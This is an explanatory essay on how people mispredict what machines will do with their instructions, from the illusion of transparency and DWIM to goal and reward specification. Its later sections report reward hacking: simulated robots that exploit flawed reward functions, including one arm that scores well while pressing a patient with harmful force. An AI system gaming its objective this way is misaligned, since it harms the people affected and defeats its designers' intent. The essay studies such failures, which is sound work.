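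The housemate can also ask what was meant. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, cites research in which people in conversation stopped to fix a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes. People can therefore make short, vague requests of each other with little risk, since one of them will usually notice a misunderstanding. Abbaschian also cites a study by Corti and Gillespie, who found that people start such repairs less often when they know they are talking to an artificial agent.

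### How clear people think they are

In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a psychologist at Stanford, asked people to tap the rhythms of well-known songs on a table while a listener tried to name them. The tappers expected listeners to recognize about half the songs, but they recognized only three out of 120. Tappers can't help hearing the tune in their heads, while listeners hear only knocks.

People overestimate how well they communicate through ordinary speech and writing, as well as through tapping. Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, had speakers read out ambiguous sentences, such as "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", and try to convey one meaning. Justin Kruger and colleagues (2005) had people send a partner serious and sarcastic statements by email or voice recording. More recently, Lau and colleagues repeated the ambiguous-sentence test with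 Chinese phrases, and Language Log's *Illusions of understanding* gives their figures.

| What people tried to get across | Success they expected | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| The name of a song, by tapping its rhythm | 50% | 2.5% |
| One meaning of an ambiguous English sentence, aloud | 72% | 61% |
| A serious or sarcastic tone, by voice | 78% | 73% |
| A serious or sarcastic tone, by email | 78% | 56% |
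| One meaning of an ambiguous Chinese phrase, aloud | 70% | 44% |

In Kruger's study, senders expected their partners to recognize sarcasm as well in an email as in a voice recording, but partners who read the emails did little better than the 50 percent they would have got by guessing. The senders could "hear" the sarcasm in their own messages. They became less overconfident when they first had to say a message aloud in the opposite tone.

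The speakers in Keysar and Henly's experiment erred mainly by thinking they had been understood when they hadn't. According to Yudkowsky (2007), in *Illusion of Transparency*, when a listener had misunderstood, the speaker believed the listener had understood 46 percent of the time. When a listener had understood, the speaker doubted it only 12 percent of the time. The university's news story, Schonwlad's *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, instead reports that listeners had misunderstood in 46 percent of the cases where speakers felt understood. Based on the other numbers, that share should be about 25 percent.

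Keysar and Henly had warned the speakers that the sentences were ambiguous, but the speakers still overestimated how often they would be understood. People who knew the intended meaning but only listened to recordings expected 56 percent of the messages to succeed, slightly fewer than actually did. So knowing the intended meaning can't fully explain the speakers' overestimates. Keysar thought that the effort of speaking makes it hard for speakers to notice how little their words convey.

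These experimenters chose messages that were easy to misunderstand and didn't let listeners ask questions, so people probably do better in everyday life. Still, professionals make the same mistake at work. A paper excerpted in the University of Chicago's *All research* describes hospital interns handing over patients at the end of a shift. For 60 percent of the patients, the incoming intern did not identify what the departing intern thought was the most important information, though the interns considered the handover good. Typing a command is more like the experiments than conversation, because the message goes one way, without tone of voice, and the software usually acts on it before anyone can clarify it.

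### The hidden mind in the computer

In *Language-independent conceptual "bugs" in novice programming*, Pea (1986) studied mistakes that beginners make in any programming language, whether they are in primary school or college. He traced them to one "superbug", a habit of acting as if a hidden mind in the language could work out what the programmer meant.

One of these mistakes involves programs like this:

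```
IF SIZE = 10 THEN PRINT "HELLO"
FOR SIZE = 1 TO 10
    PRINT SIZE
NEXT SIZE
```

Suppose `SIZE` starts at 0. The computer tests the first line once, while `SIZE` is still 0, and moves on. It then prints the numbers from 1 to 10 and never prints "HELLO". A beginner may expect "HELLO" to appear when `SIZE` reaches 10, because a person told "if the size is 10, say hello" would keep watching for a 10. That expectation would be right for trigger-action services such as IFTTT, which keep checking their conditions.

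Beginners also leave out lines or values as though the computer already knew them, and assume a program knows what its later lines are for. Yet Pea reported that they would firmly deny that a computer can think. Asking them whether computers have minds would therefore not reveal the problem, which shows up only when they write a program or predict what one will do.

A simpler explanation is that beginners know what "if" means in English but haven't learned what it means in a program. They would then make the same mistake without assuming that the computer has a mind. Pea's examples don't rule this out, and Tenenberg and Ben-David Kolikant wrote in 2014 that there was almost no systematic research on how many students treat computers as having intentions. The two explanations can complement each other, though, because the English meaning of "if" can't explain why somebody omits a value that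 the program plainly needs.

English words in a programming language may also make people too confident that they understand it. In a 2026 study reported on the University of Chicago page, Italian speakers overestimated their understanding of spoken Spanish more than their understanding of a Chinese dialect, while Mandarin speakers overestimated more with the dialect. A programming language isn't a closely related human language, but `IF` and `THEN` could give a reader the same false sense of understanding.

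### Instructions from people who don't program

In *Natural Language Programming* (1981), Lance Miller of IBM asked college students with no programming experience to explain in English how to solve problems with personnel files. Their instructions were short and relied heavily on context. They seldom said what to do if a condition wasn't met, and they dealt with whole groups of records at once rather than one by one.

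Someone instructing a machine as if it were a person might write "put everyone over 60 on a list". A traditional program would need to fetch the first record, compare the age with 60, add the name to the list if the age is higher, do nothing if it isn't, go on to the next record and stop after the last. A clerk wouldn't need these steps spelled out, and would probably ask about a record with no age on it, which neither the instruction nor the program covers.

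John Pane, Chotirat Ratanamahatana and Brad Myers (2001) showed ten- and eleven-year-olds scenes from the video game *Pac-Man* and asked how they would tell a computer to make those things happen. A little over half of the statements were rules about events, such as "when he eats all the dots, he goes to the next level". In a second study, children and adults worked on tables of data. Like Miller's students, they preferred to describe a whole group at once. They also used small words loosely. "And" had several meanings, and "then" often meant "afterwards".

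The looseness of everyday English causes trouble when a person copies a sentence into a formal notation. Someone who wants to delete "the files from Monday and Tuesday" means the files from both days. But a search for files dated Monday *and* dated Tuesday finds nothing, since no file has two dates, so the person has to use "or" instead.

Nobody had told these people how the computer would read their words, so their instructions weren't failed predictions. The instructions do show which parts feel unnecessary to somebody who has only ever instructed people. Some of these habits are easy to accommodate, so language designers can choose to support them. Many database languages, for example, already let people act on a whole group of records without writing a loop.

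### A photocopier's replies

In the 1980s Xerox had a photocopier with a help system that displayed instructions one step at a time. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman filmed pairs of people using it for the first time and described the results in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). The pairs talked constantly about what they were trying to do, but the copier couldn't hear them and detected little beyond things like pressed buttons and opened covers.

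People read each new display as a reply to what they had just done. That's sensible between people, because if you do what somebody asks and they ask again, you have probably done it wrong. But the copier could show the same instruction again because the next page needed the same step. Some users who had done everything right concluded that they had failed and started looking for the mistake.

A user could also misunderstand an instruction and do something else that triggered the same sensor. The copier then went on to its next instruction, and the user took this as a sign that all was well. They might not discover the mistake until several steps later, when the copies came out wrong. Norman's gulf of evaluation is wide here because the next instruction seems to confirm that the user did the right thing, when it shows only that a sensor was triggered.

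### Whether to treat a machine as having aims

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that thinking of a machine as if it had a mind is often the best way to predict what it will do. If he is right, the cases of Pea's students and Suchman's users don't show that people should never do so.

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance works from its physical makeup. Someone taking the design stance assumes that it will work as designed, as people do when they set an alarm clock. Someone taking the intentional stance treats it "as a rational agent with beliefs and desires" and asks what such an agent would do. Dennett's favorite example was a chess computer. Hardly anyone could predict its next move by following its calculations, but a decent player can assume that it "wants" to win and "knows" where the pieces are, and then look for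 a good move. If there is only one way to avoid checkmate, the player can predict the move in seconds. The prediction doesn't depend on whether the computer really wants anything.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, criticized a related habit in his 2008 essay *Ghosts in the Machine*. He argued that people imagine a program's code as orders to somebody inside the computer, who will look them over and apply common sense. Nobody is inside to do that, so the program will behave sensibly only if the code itself makes it do so. This mistake is very similar to Pea's hidden mind, but Yudkowsky was warning about people who might build powerful AI systems rather than about beginners.

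*Anthropomorphic Optimism* explains how an intelligent person could make this mistake. Some biologists once expected that animals would evolve to limit their own breeding so that the group wouldn't run out of food. Michael Wade later tested selection between groups in the laboratory by repeatedly breeding flour beetles from the smallest groups, and the beetles ate more of each other's eggs and larvae. According to Yudkowsky, the biologists' own sense of decency led them to think of restraint before cannibalism. Evolution has no sense of decency, so there was no reason for restraint to come first there too.

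Like Dennett, Yudkowsky thinks people can predict a system from its aims. In *Belief in Intelligence*, another of the 2008 essays, he points out that he couldn't predict the chess champion Garry Kasparov's moves against a weaker player, but could confidently predict who would win. His objection is only to inferring the machine's aims from one's own.

A driver who knows nothing about a route planner's algorithm can assume that it "wants" the fastest route, and correctly expect it to choose the highway over the winding coast road. The driver may also assume that it wouldn't send a car down a muddy farm track to save one minute, because no sensible person would suggest that. This second prediction is wrong if the planner is designed only to minimize travel time, because the driver has assumed an additional aim that the planner doesn't have.

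The intentional stance therefore works well when the machine reliably pursues some aim, the person knows what it is, and few actions would achieve it. It works badly when many actions would, because the person has to guess which one the machine will take and tends to pick the one they would choose themselves. It also misleads anyone who thinks that `rm *old*` is "trying" to remove old files, whereas someone who takes the design stance and reads the manual can predict correctly what the command will do.

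Yudkowsky's argument is weaker for everyday requests to language models. He was writing about machines whose behavior came from code that somebody had to get right. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing and often infers what a person meant. If asked to plan a drive to a wedding, it may well avoid the farm track without being told to. A person who expects it to be reasonable will often be right, but its training doesn't guarantee that it will share their idea of what is reasonable in an unusual case.

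### Loose briefs for people and strict ones for AI

People who work with AI every day don't seem to expect much common sense from it. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, January 2026), 16 professionals each wrote two briefs for the same project, which was supposed to take several months. One brief was for a new human colleague and the other for a competent AI system that could search the web, write documents and run code. Each person had 20 minutes per brief, and the order varied.

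The briefs for AI averaged 346 words, and those for people averaged 175. Petridis, Liu and colleagues compare the briefs for people to a compass, because they gave a direction and left the route open. The briefs for AI were more prescriptive. All 16 people told the AI in detail what to produce, and half told it where to look for information. One participant, planning a home renovation, listed the city's building and planning departments for the AI. He wouldn't have listed them for a person, because he would have hired somebody who knew to go there.

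Another worried that an AI told to "use a database" might install something powerful and hard to maintain, where a human colleague would see that the project needed something simple. Several wrote rules requiring the AI to stop and report, because they expected it to "steamroll right ahead" otherwise. After setting a strict schedule of daily reports, one had to give the AI explicit permission to explore freely, which nobody did for a human colleague.

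Unlike Pea's beginners, who left gaps for the computer to fill, these people expected the machine to be literal-minded. But their briefs still partly assume a hidden mind. An instruction to ask "if you are ever uncertain" works only if the AI can tell when it is uncertain and treats that as a reason to stop, which a literal-minded machine is unlikely to do.

Distrust only partly explains the difference in length. Participants also thought of human attention as scarce and AI attention as almost unlimited. One said she wouldn't give a person 5,000 files at once but was happy to give an AI everything. So participants may have kept their briefs for people short out of politeness as well as confidence. The sample was also small, and everyone in it worked at the same company as the researchers, who are at Google DeepMind.

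More importantly, nobody ran the briefs, so the study shows only what experienced users believed an AI would do with a loose instruction. Their caution may be well founded, or it may be as unnecessary as many of the extra presses of CLEAR in Norman's calculator study. Some of it may also be out of date, because the participants had in mind models such as Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, and companies have released several generations since.

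### What "likely" means to a language model

A model may understand a request in the ordinary sense and still take a word to be stronger or weaker than the person meant. Mayank Kejriwal and two colleagues asked language models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to assign probabilities to 17 phrases such as "probable" and "little chance". Ballon reports in *When "Probably" Isn't Enough* that the models' answers differed significantly from people's for 13 of the 17. People took "likely" to mean a chance of about two in three, while GPT-4 often put it nearer four in five. The two agreed closely on extremes like "almost certain".

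In *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, an article for the public, Kejriwal (2026) says that a model might use "likely" to mean 80 percent while a reader takes it to mean 65 percent. This goes a little further than the experiment, in which models translated given words into numbers. The number a model assigns to a word could differ from the probability it uses that word to express.

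Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, gave each of 19 mostly newer models a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked separately what number the word stood for. For most models the second number was roughly the same as the first, but for a few the match was no better than chance.

On the simpler task of turning 11 words into numbers, the models as a group came close to an average of 20 human studies. They put the words in the same order as people did and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The models gave somewhat higher numbers for most other words. Their numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" were five or six points higher on average. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

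The newer results are more reassuring than Kejriwal's, but it's hard to say why, because the later test used newer models, took its human figures from different studies, and presented single words, whereas Kejriwal's team put the phrases into sentences and longer passages. Context could matter a good deal. Belem and colleagues, cited by Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, found that models gave the same word a higher number when it was attached to a statement the models rated as true. People did this too, but much less.

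An average can also hide differences between people. The average human rating for "possible" is 37 mostly because some people put it near zero and others near 50. A model that matched the average would still misunderstand many users, as another person would.

These differences could matter in an instruction such as "delete any file I'm unlikely to need". Suppose the user means a chance below 10 percent, the agent interprets it as below 20 percent, and 100 of the files each have a 15 percent chance of being needed. The agent would delete all 100 files, which the user expected it to keep, and the user would later need about 15 of them. Neither study tested agents on instructions like this one. Writing "less than a 10 percent chance" would make the threshold clear, but the agent would still have to estimate the chance for every file.

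## Stating a goal instead of the steps

A person who gives a machine a goal and leaves it to find the steps may not know what it will do, even if the goal is worded precisely. Suppose a full disk holds 40 backups of 3 gigabytes each and a 120-gigabyte folder of family videos. If the owner tells the machine to delete backups one at a time, oldest first, until 100 gigabytes are free, it deletes the 34 oldest. If the owner instead tells a planner to free 100 gigabytes with as few deletions as possible, it deletes the video folder, because that takes one deletion instead of 34.

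The owner can predict what the procedure will do by following its steps, but to predict what the planner will do, they have to find the best solution themselves, or at least notice that deleting the videos is quicker, which is the work they wanted the planner to do. With a goal, the owner does know that 100 gigabytes will be free if the planner succeeds, whereas with a procedure they have to check that it frees enough. But they can't tell from the goal what else the planner will change along the way.

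### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

The mathematician Norbert Wiener described this danger in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner could go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of bottles that nobody would buy, before finding out that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learned to fight wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game didn't match what the country wanted, the machine could win on points at the cost of the country's survival.

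Wiener compared such machines to folk-tale magic that grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it from a factory as compensation after its machinery kills his son. Wiener concluded that if people can't effectively interfere with a machine once it has started, they need to be certain that its purpose is the one they want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

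The condition about interfering matters because Wiener thought machines could act faster than people could understand them, so someone who could stop a machine might not know in time that they should. A factory owner who counted the unsold bottles every week could correct a badly stated purpose before it did much harm, but the owner of the videos couldn't, because a single deletion leaves no time to step in.

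Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers program at IBM, replied in the same journal four months later. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what people put into a machine comes out of it. He also argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

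Wiener had already rejected this view in his article, using checkers as one example. He wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, a learning program could beat the person who had programmed it. Samuel could accept that example without giving up his position, since a person had written the rules by which the program learned. But that person could hardly have foreseen the program's winning moves.

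Samuel was largely explaining where a machine's behavior comes from, while Wiener was asking whether people will understand it in time. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" are compatible with both answers. Deleting the videos follows from the owner's goal by the planner's rules, but the owner never thought of it. Samuel (1981) still disagreed with Wiener two decades later, and wrote that people who shared Wiener's view were "flaying the computer for man's failings". Blaming people may be fair, but it doesn't help the owner predict what the planner will do.

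### Formal definitions of a goal and a reward

A planner usually takes its goal as a list of facts that must be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is at the door". Learning systems usually take a reward function instead, which gives points for situations or actions. Developers train the system to collect the largest total it can, and they often make later points count for less. If the system earns r₁ points on its first step, r₂ on its second and so on, the total is

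r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1. Suppose a robot gets 50 points for ending its task while it holds a suitcase, and γ is 0.9. Those points are worth 32.8 if the robot ends the task on its fifth step and 23.9 if it does so on its eighth. A system that maximizes the total will therefore take the shortest way to the suitcase, although nobody told it to hurry.

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, define what it means to give such instructions correctly. They start with a domain, which consists of a starting situation and the effects of every possible action. An objective is either a goal or a reward function. A trace is the full sequence of situations and actions that results when the machine carries out a solution. The definitions are then:

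- **Specification:** given a domain and the trace a person wants, find an objective for which that trace is an optimal solution. An objective that fails this test is misspecified.
- **Prediction:** given a domain, an objective and a trace, say whether the trace is an optimal solution.
- **Underspecification:** an objective is underspecified if traces other than the wanted one are also optimal.
- **Overspecification:** an objective is overspecified if it isn't underspecified but a smaller objective would also have picked out the wanted trace.

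In the terms of the first section, specification starts from the intended action, and prediction tests the expected one.

The goal of freeing 100 gigabytes with the fewest deletions is misspecified, because deleting 34 backups isn't an optimal solution. If the owner adds that the videos must survive, deleting the 34 oldest backups becomes optimal, but so does deleting any other set of 34. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose 34 of the 40 backups, so the goal is badly underspecified. Adding that the six newest backups must survive would settle which backups are deleted, but the planner could still delete them in any order. Each order is a different trace, so the goal would still count as underspecified. The definition therefore covers both harmless and harmful differences, and only the owner knows which ones matter.

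"Correct" also means less here than it seems to. Rani and colleagues prove that a reward function can be correct for some behavior that no goal can produce, such as a robot taking a detour, which a planner that looks for the shortest plan will never choose. Their proof uses a reward function that gives zero points for everything, so every behavior is optimal, including the detour. That reward function is correct by this definition, but it gives the person no reason to expect the robot to take the detour.

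### Whether people find goals easier than rewards

Researchers often assume that ordinary people find goals easier to state than reward functions, because people talk about goals all the time. Rani and colleagues tested this with three simple tasks: a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car delivering a passenger. Each task had six or seven facts and four or five actions. Most participants had never taken a course in AI.

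In the main study, 15 people watched videos of a robot's behavior and wrote instructions meant to produce it. For a goal, they listed the facts the robot should make true. For a reward function, they filled in a grid with the points the robot would get for taking each action while each fact was true. Another 15 people did the reverse, choosing which of three videos matched a given goal or reward function.

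| | Answers of each kind | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing instructions, main study | 45 | 18% | 47% |
| Writing instructions, with clearer videos | 15 | 73% | 67% |
| Writing instructions, with points for facts alone | 15 | 67% | 67% |
| Predicting behavior | 45 | 93% | 91% |

The low score for goals in the main study came mostly from people including facts that were true only partway through, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot had put the suitcase down before the end. No plan could satisfy such a goal. These people were describing the steps, when the goal should have described only the final result. A reward function can allow for this, because it can give points for things that happen along the way.

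In the first follow-up, five people saw videos with animations that showed when a fact stopped being true, and the gap disappeared. So the main study probably measured confusion about what a goal is more than a general difficulty with goals. In the second follow-up, 15 people worked on the suitcase task with a simpler reward function that gave points for facts and ignored actions. They did equally well with both kinds of instruction.

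The parity is unexpected, but the follow-ups were so small that they could easily have missed a real difference of 20 points. In the main study, people took an average of 149 seconds to write a reward function and 82 seconds to write a goal, and they rated rewards as more demanding. Most said that goals were easier (87 percent) and more intuitive (73 percent). Which kind of instruction they found easier was therefore a poor guide to which one they got right.

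More than nine out of ten predictions were correct, but people only had to recognize the right behavior among three videos, and guessing would have scored 33 percent. Someone who gives a planner a real goal doesn't get a short list that includes the unwanted solution. In Siu and colleagues' robot study, people had to consider every plan that a set of rules allowed, and they were right only 45 percent of the time.

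Rani and colleagues also point out that nothing in their tasks happened by chance and that their robots couldn't get stuck in loops. The tasks therefore leave out a common way for reward functions to fail.

### A robot that never leaves the water

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people an hour to train a simulated robot on a small grid. The aim was to keep the robot fed for as many of 200 steps as possible. One corner of the grid contained food and another water. The robot counted as hungry on any step when it hadn't just eaten, and it couldn't eat while thirsty. It had a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty on each step, and only drinking removed the thirst.

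Participants had to choose how many points a robot would get in each of four situations, the combinations of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. All had studied reinforcement learning, which trains systems through rewards, or had used it in research, and 17 were doctoral students. An easy correct answer was to give 1 point whenever the robot was fed and 0 otherwise, and all the learning algorithms on offer could learn from it. But 97 percent tried to help by scoring the other situations too, and 53 percent submitted a reward function that failed in at least some layouts of the grid.

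It's easy to make this mistake with numbers that look sensible. Suppose a designer gives −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 1 for being fed. The worst situation gets the lowest score and the best gets the highest. Suppose also that the food is six steps from the water. A successful trip from the water to the food and back looks like this:

| Part of the trip | Steps | Points |
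|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food | 6 | 6 × 0.5 = 3 |
| Eat until thirst strikes | 10 on average | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 6 | 6 × −1 = −6 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 23 | 7.5, or about 0.33 a step |

A robot that stays at the water and keeps drinking never eats. On average, it scores 0.5 points a step for ten steps before it becomes thirsty, then −1 for one step before the next drink removes the thirst. That makes 4 points in 11 steps, or about 0.36 a step, slightly better than a successful trip.

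The comparison is worse than this because many trips fail. The chance of getting through six steps without becoming thirsty is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. On the other 47 percent of trips, the robot has to turn back without eating anything. Once we include these trips, the intended behavior earns about 0.18 points a step, half as much as drinking forever, so a system that maximizes the total will stay at the water.

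If the food is only three steps away, the intended behavior earns about 0.44 points a step, and the same scores work. A designer who tested the robot in that layout would see it eating and drinking as planned and have no reason to suspect the scores. In Booth and colleagues' study, 83 percent of the reward functions participants submitted were correct when the food and water were in neighboring corners, but only 47 percent were correct when they were in opposite corners.

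Participants explained their reasoning aloud as they worked. At some point, 83 percent judged how good each situation was by itself, as if grading it. Only 30 percent mentioned that points add up over time. People made a similar mistake about the department store in Cronin and colleagues' study, where they looked at the flow in a single minute instead of the accumulated total.

Knowing about the problem didn't always prevent it. One participant said that giving the robot points for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because it would collect points at the water instead of looking for food. The same person submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 points for that situation, and it failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

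The participants were mostly students working under time pressure on one artificial task, so 53 percent isn't an estimate of how often professionals get rewards wrong. But real tasks have far more than four situations to score, and professionals don't seem to rely on foresight. In a separate survey of 24 experienced practitioners, 92 percent said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

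Someone predicting what a trained robot will do needs to know about its learning algorithm as well as its reward function, because training may not find the best behavior even when the reward function is correct. Booth and colleagues trained robots with the same reward function, which was correct in at least the easier layouts, but with different algorithms. During a million steps of practice, robots trained with one standard algorithm were fed for an average of 232,055 steps, and those trained with another for an average of 107. A larger repeat found a smaller but still clear difference.

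### High scores for strange behavior

Developers increasingly have language models write reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a benchmark study from October 2026, compared several ways of doing this with simulated robots. In each, a language model wrote reward functions from a description of the task, software trained a robot on them, and the model used the results to revise the functions. Most methods kept the reward function whose robot scored highest under the test's own scoring rule.

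The rule for walking rewarded the robot for staying upright, moving at about one meter per second and using little effort, which sounds like a reasonable description of walking. Two people rated video clips of 67 trained behaviors in the walking and crawling tasks. Nine behaviors scored above 75 percent, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The robots flailed along instead of walking or crawling as a person would.

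This could have been a quirk of training rather than a fault in the rule. To check, the researchers scripted two behaviors themselves, hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place. Both earned scores similar to those of the trained robots, so the rule would have rewarded hopping backwards even though no robot had learned to do it.

A more worrying case came from a set of tasks in which a robot arm cares for a patient. One robot learned to scratch an itch and scored well, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The scoring rules already included terms for contact force, so whoever wrote them had considered the force but still hadn't ruled this out.

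Both raters co-wrote the paper and knew the study's purpose, but not which method had produced each clip. They agreed much more about whether a robot had achieved its task (a correlation of 0.83) than about whether it had done so naturally (0.54). The weaker agreement on naturalness matters little for walking and crawling, where 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. The simulator measured the force on the patient's arm, so that result didn't depend on the raters.

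Watching a robot may not reveal such problems. In the care tasks, the raters' judgments of success matched the scores only weakly (0.36), partly because they couldn't see from the video whether the tool was touching the patient or how hard it pressed. A person could therefore state a goal, watch the robot achieve it and approve the result without learning that the robot would have hurt someone.

### Treating a reward as evidence

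*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a machine should treat a stated reward as evidence of what its designer wants, rather than taking it literally as the machines discussed so far have done. The paper compares this to Grice's account of conversation. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red will usually conclude that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Similarly, a machine can infer what a designer wants from the reward they wrote and the situations they had in mind when writing it.

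In one example, an engineer named Alice designs a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She has only thought about grass and dirt, but the robot later comes across lava. If it takes the reward literally, it may drive straight through the lava, because Alice gave no penalty for it.

The alternative method assumes that Alice's reward leads to good behavior in the places she considered. It treats the probability that she would write a particular reward as proportional to exp(βV), where V is the value of the resulting behavior in those places, judged by what she really wants, and β is how good the robot assumes she is at designing rewards. The robot then infers which aims could have led her to write the reward she did. The places Alice considered had no lava, so her reward is equally good evidence for aims that penalize lava, ignore it or favor it.

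Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each step. It can take a short route of four steps, one of them across lava, or a long route of eight steps that avoids the lava. The table shows the total for each route under three possible views of lava.

| What crossing lava is really worth | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +10 | +6 | −8 |

A literal robot uses the middle row and takes the short route. A cautious robot compares the worst case for each route, −14 for the short one and −8 for the long one, and takes the long one. In simulations, the cautious method avoided lava more reliably than the literal one. Both methods did worse when the robot first had to sort what it sensed into grass, dirt or target, because it could mistake lava for the target.

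Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot built to avoid whatever its designer didn't consider will also avoid good surprises, such as a large pot of gold. The designer may find this avoidance as hard to foresee as the drive through the lava. To predict the robot's route, Alice would need to know which situations the robot infers she had in mind, as well as the reward she wrote.

Booth and colleagues' results partly support the proposal, because many of their participants' rewards worked in the easier layouts but failed in the harder ones. A machine should rely on such a reward only in familiar conditions. But the method also assumes that designers make random errors, and the participants shared a systematic one, ignoring how points add up. Some of their rewards failed even in the easier layouts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method on simulated designers and left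 systematic errors and real people for later work.

### Designing rewards one environment at a time

Another approach is to simplify the designer's job. Designers usually look for a single reward function that works in every test environment, but a change that fixes the robot's behavior in one can spoil it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate reward for each environment. Software then combined the rewards by treating each one as evidence about a single underlying aim, much as in Alice's case.

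A robot arm in a home needs to keep away from people and fragile objects. One room might contain a person and a vase, and another only a vase. A designer working on the second room can decide how far the arm should stay from the vase without thinking about the person. The designer then has fewer things to consider together, which matters because people cope badly with more than a few interacting variables.

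In one study, 30 people set rewards for a robot crossing five grids with different kinds of terrain. In another, 60 people set rewards for a simulated robot arm near a person, a vase and a table. Averaged over the two studies, working on one environment at a time took 51 percent less time than working on all of them together. It also led to 70 percent lower regret in new environments, meaning the robots lost less value compared with the best possible behavior.

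The new method's advantage depended on how well the problem could be divided. It was clearest when each grid contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. The two methods performed about the same when every grid contained all five, because people had to weigh everything together anyway, and when each grid contained only two, because the choices were easy with either method. With three, seven or nine grids instead of five, the new method still led to better behavior but didn't save a significant amount of time.

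When many different rewards would send the robot along the desired path, people found one faster than when only a few would, but it was more likely to fail in new environments. A designer who sees the robot do the right thing on the first attempt may therefore have learned very little about how it will behave elsewhere.

Participants also had less to work out than a real designer would. Ratner and colleagues showed them the path the robot was supposed to take, so they never had to decide what they wanted. In the robot arm study, they could change a setting, see where the arm would go and try again, so they could succeed without predicting what a setting would do.

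## Software that guesses what the user meant

Alice's robot, which treats her reward as evidence of what she wants, is one of many attempts to make software act on what people mean instead of what they wrote. If software did this reliably, people wouldn't need to know how it reads file patterns or word order, but they would still need to predict its guesses, which can depend on facts they can't see.

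### Do What I Mean

In the 1960s the computer scientist Warren Teitelman added a feature called "Do What I Mean", or DWIM, to a version of the programming language Lisp. If someone typed a name that Lisp didn't recognize, such as `LENGHT`, DWIM compared it with the names Lisp did recognize, found `LENGTH` and ran that instead. It also corrected other typing errors, such as an 8 typed instead of a bracket because the person hadn't held Shift. Users could choose a cautious setting, in which they had to approve most corrections first, or a trusting one, in which DWIM usually made corrections without approval.

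The Jargon File, a collection of programmers' slang and folklore, describes how this went wrong at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. Teitelman had added DWIM to the program that ran typed commands. The text editor there named backup files by adding `$` to the original name, so a colleague who wanted to free some disk space typed `delete *$`. There were no backup files, so DWIM reported that it couldn't find `*$`, interpreted the command as `delete *`, and started deleting everything on the disk. He stopped it after losing about half a dozen files.

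| `delete *$` | If there are backup files | If there are none |
|---|---|---|
| Without DWIM | Deletes the backups | Reports that nothing matches |
| With DWIM | Deletes the backups | Starts deleting every file |

The colleague had typed exactly what he meant. A command that matches nothing normally does nothing, so he had no reason to check first whether any backups existed, but DWIM made it dangerous to run the command when there were none. The story may be exaggerated, but the same thing could happen with any software that treats a command with no effect as a misspelling of one that has an effect.

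According to the Jargon File, Teitelman designed DWIM to fix his own typing errors, and it often miscorrected other people's. Some users said the name stood for "Damn Warren's Infernal Machine". Teitelman could presumably predict its corrections better than they could, because the rules came from his own habits.

### Dijkstra's objection to programming in English

In a 1978 note, *On the Foolishness of "Natural Language Programming"*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued against giving machines instructions in ordinary language. Supporters hoped the machine would take over some of the work of being precise. Dijkstra replied that the total amount of work isn't fixed, because communicating across the interface also takes work, and a vaguer language could leave both the person and the machine with more to do.

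He also thought that formal notation protects people from confused thinking. Its few simple rules exclude a lot of nonsense that people can easily write in English without noticing. "Keep the newest backup that works and delete the rest" leaves out how to tell whether a backup works and what to do if none does, though it sounds complete. Anyone who programs this has to write a test for "works", and the program will do something definite if every backup fails that test.

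Dijkstra supported this with the history of mathematics, which he said stalled when people relied on words and pictures and advanced once they had well-designed symbols. He suspected that machines programmed in people's native languages would be "as damned difficult to make as they would be to use."

A year later, Bruce Ballard and Alan Biermann described NLC, a system which partly addresses his point. People typed English commands about tables of numbers and watched NLC carry them out on example data. If NLC misread a sentence, they could see the wrong numbers change. Watching for mistakes works well with a table of examples, where a mistake does no harm, but less well with a command that deletes files.

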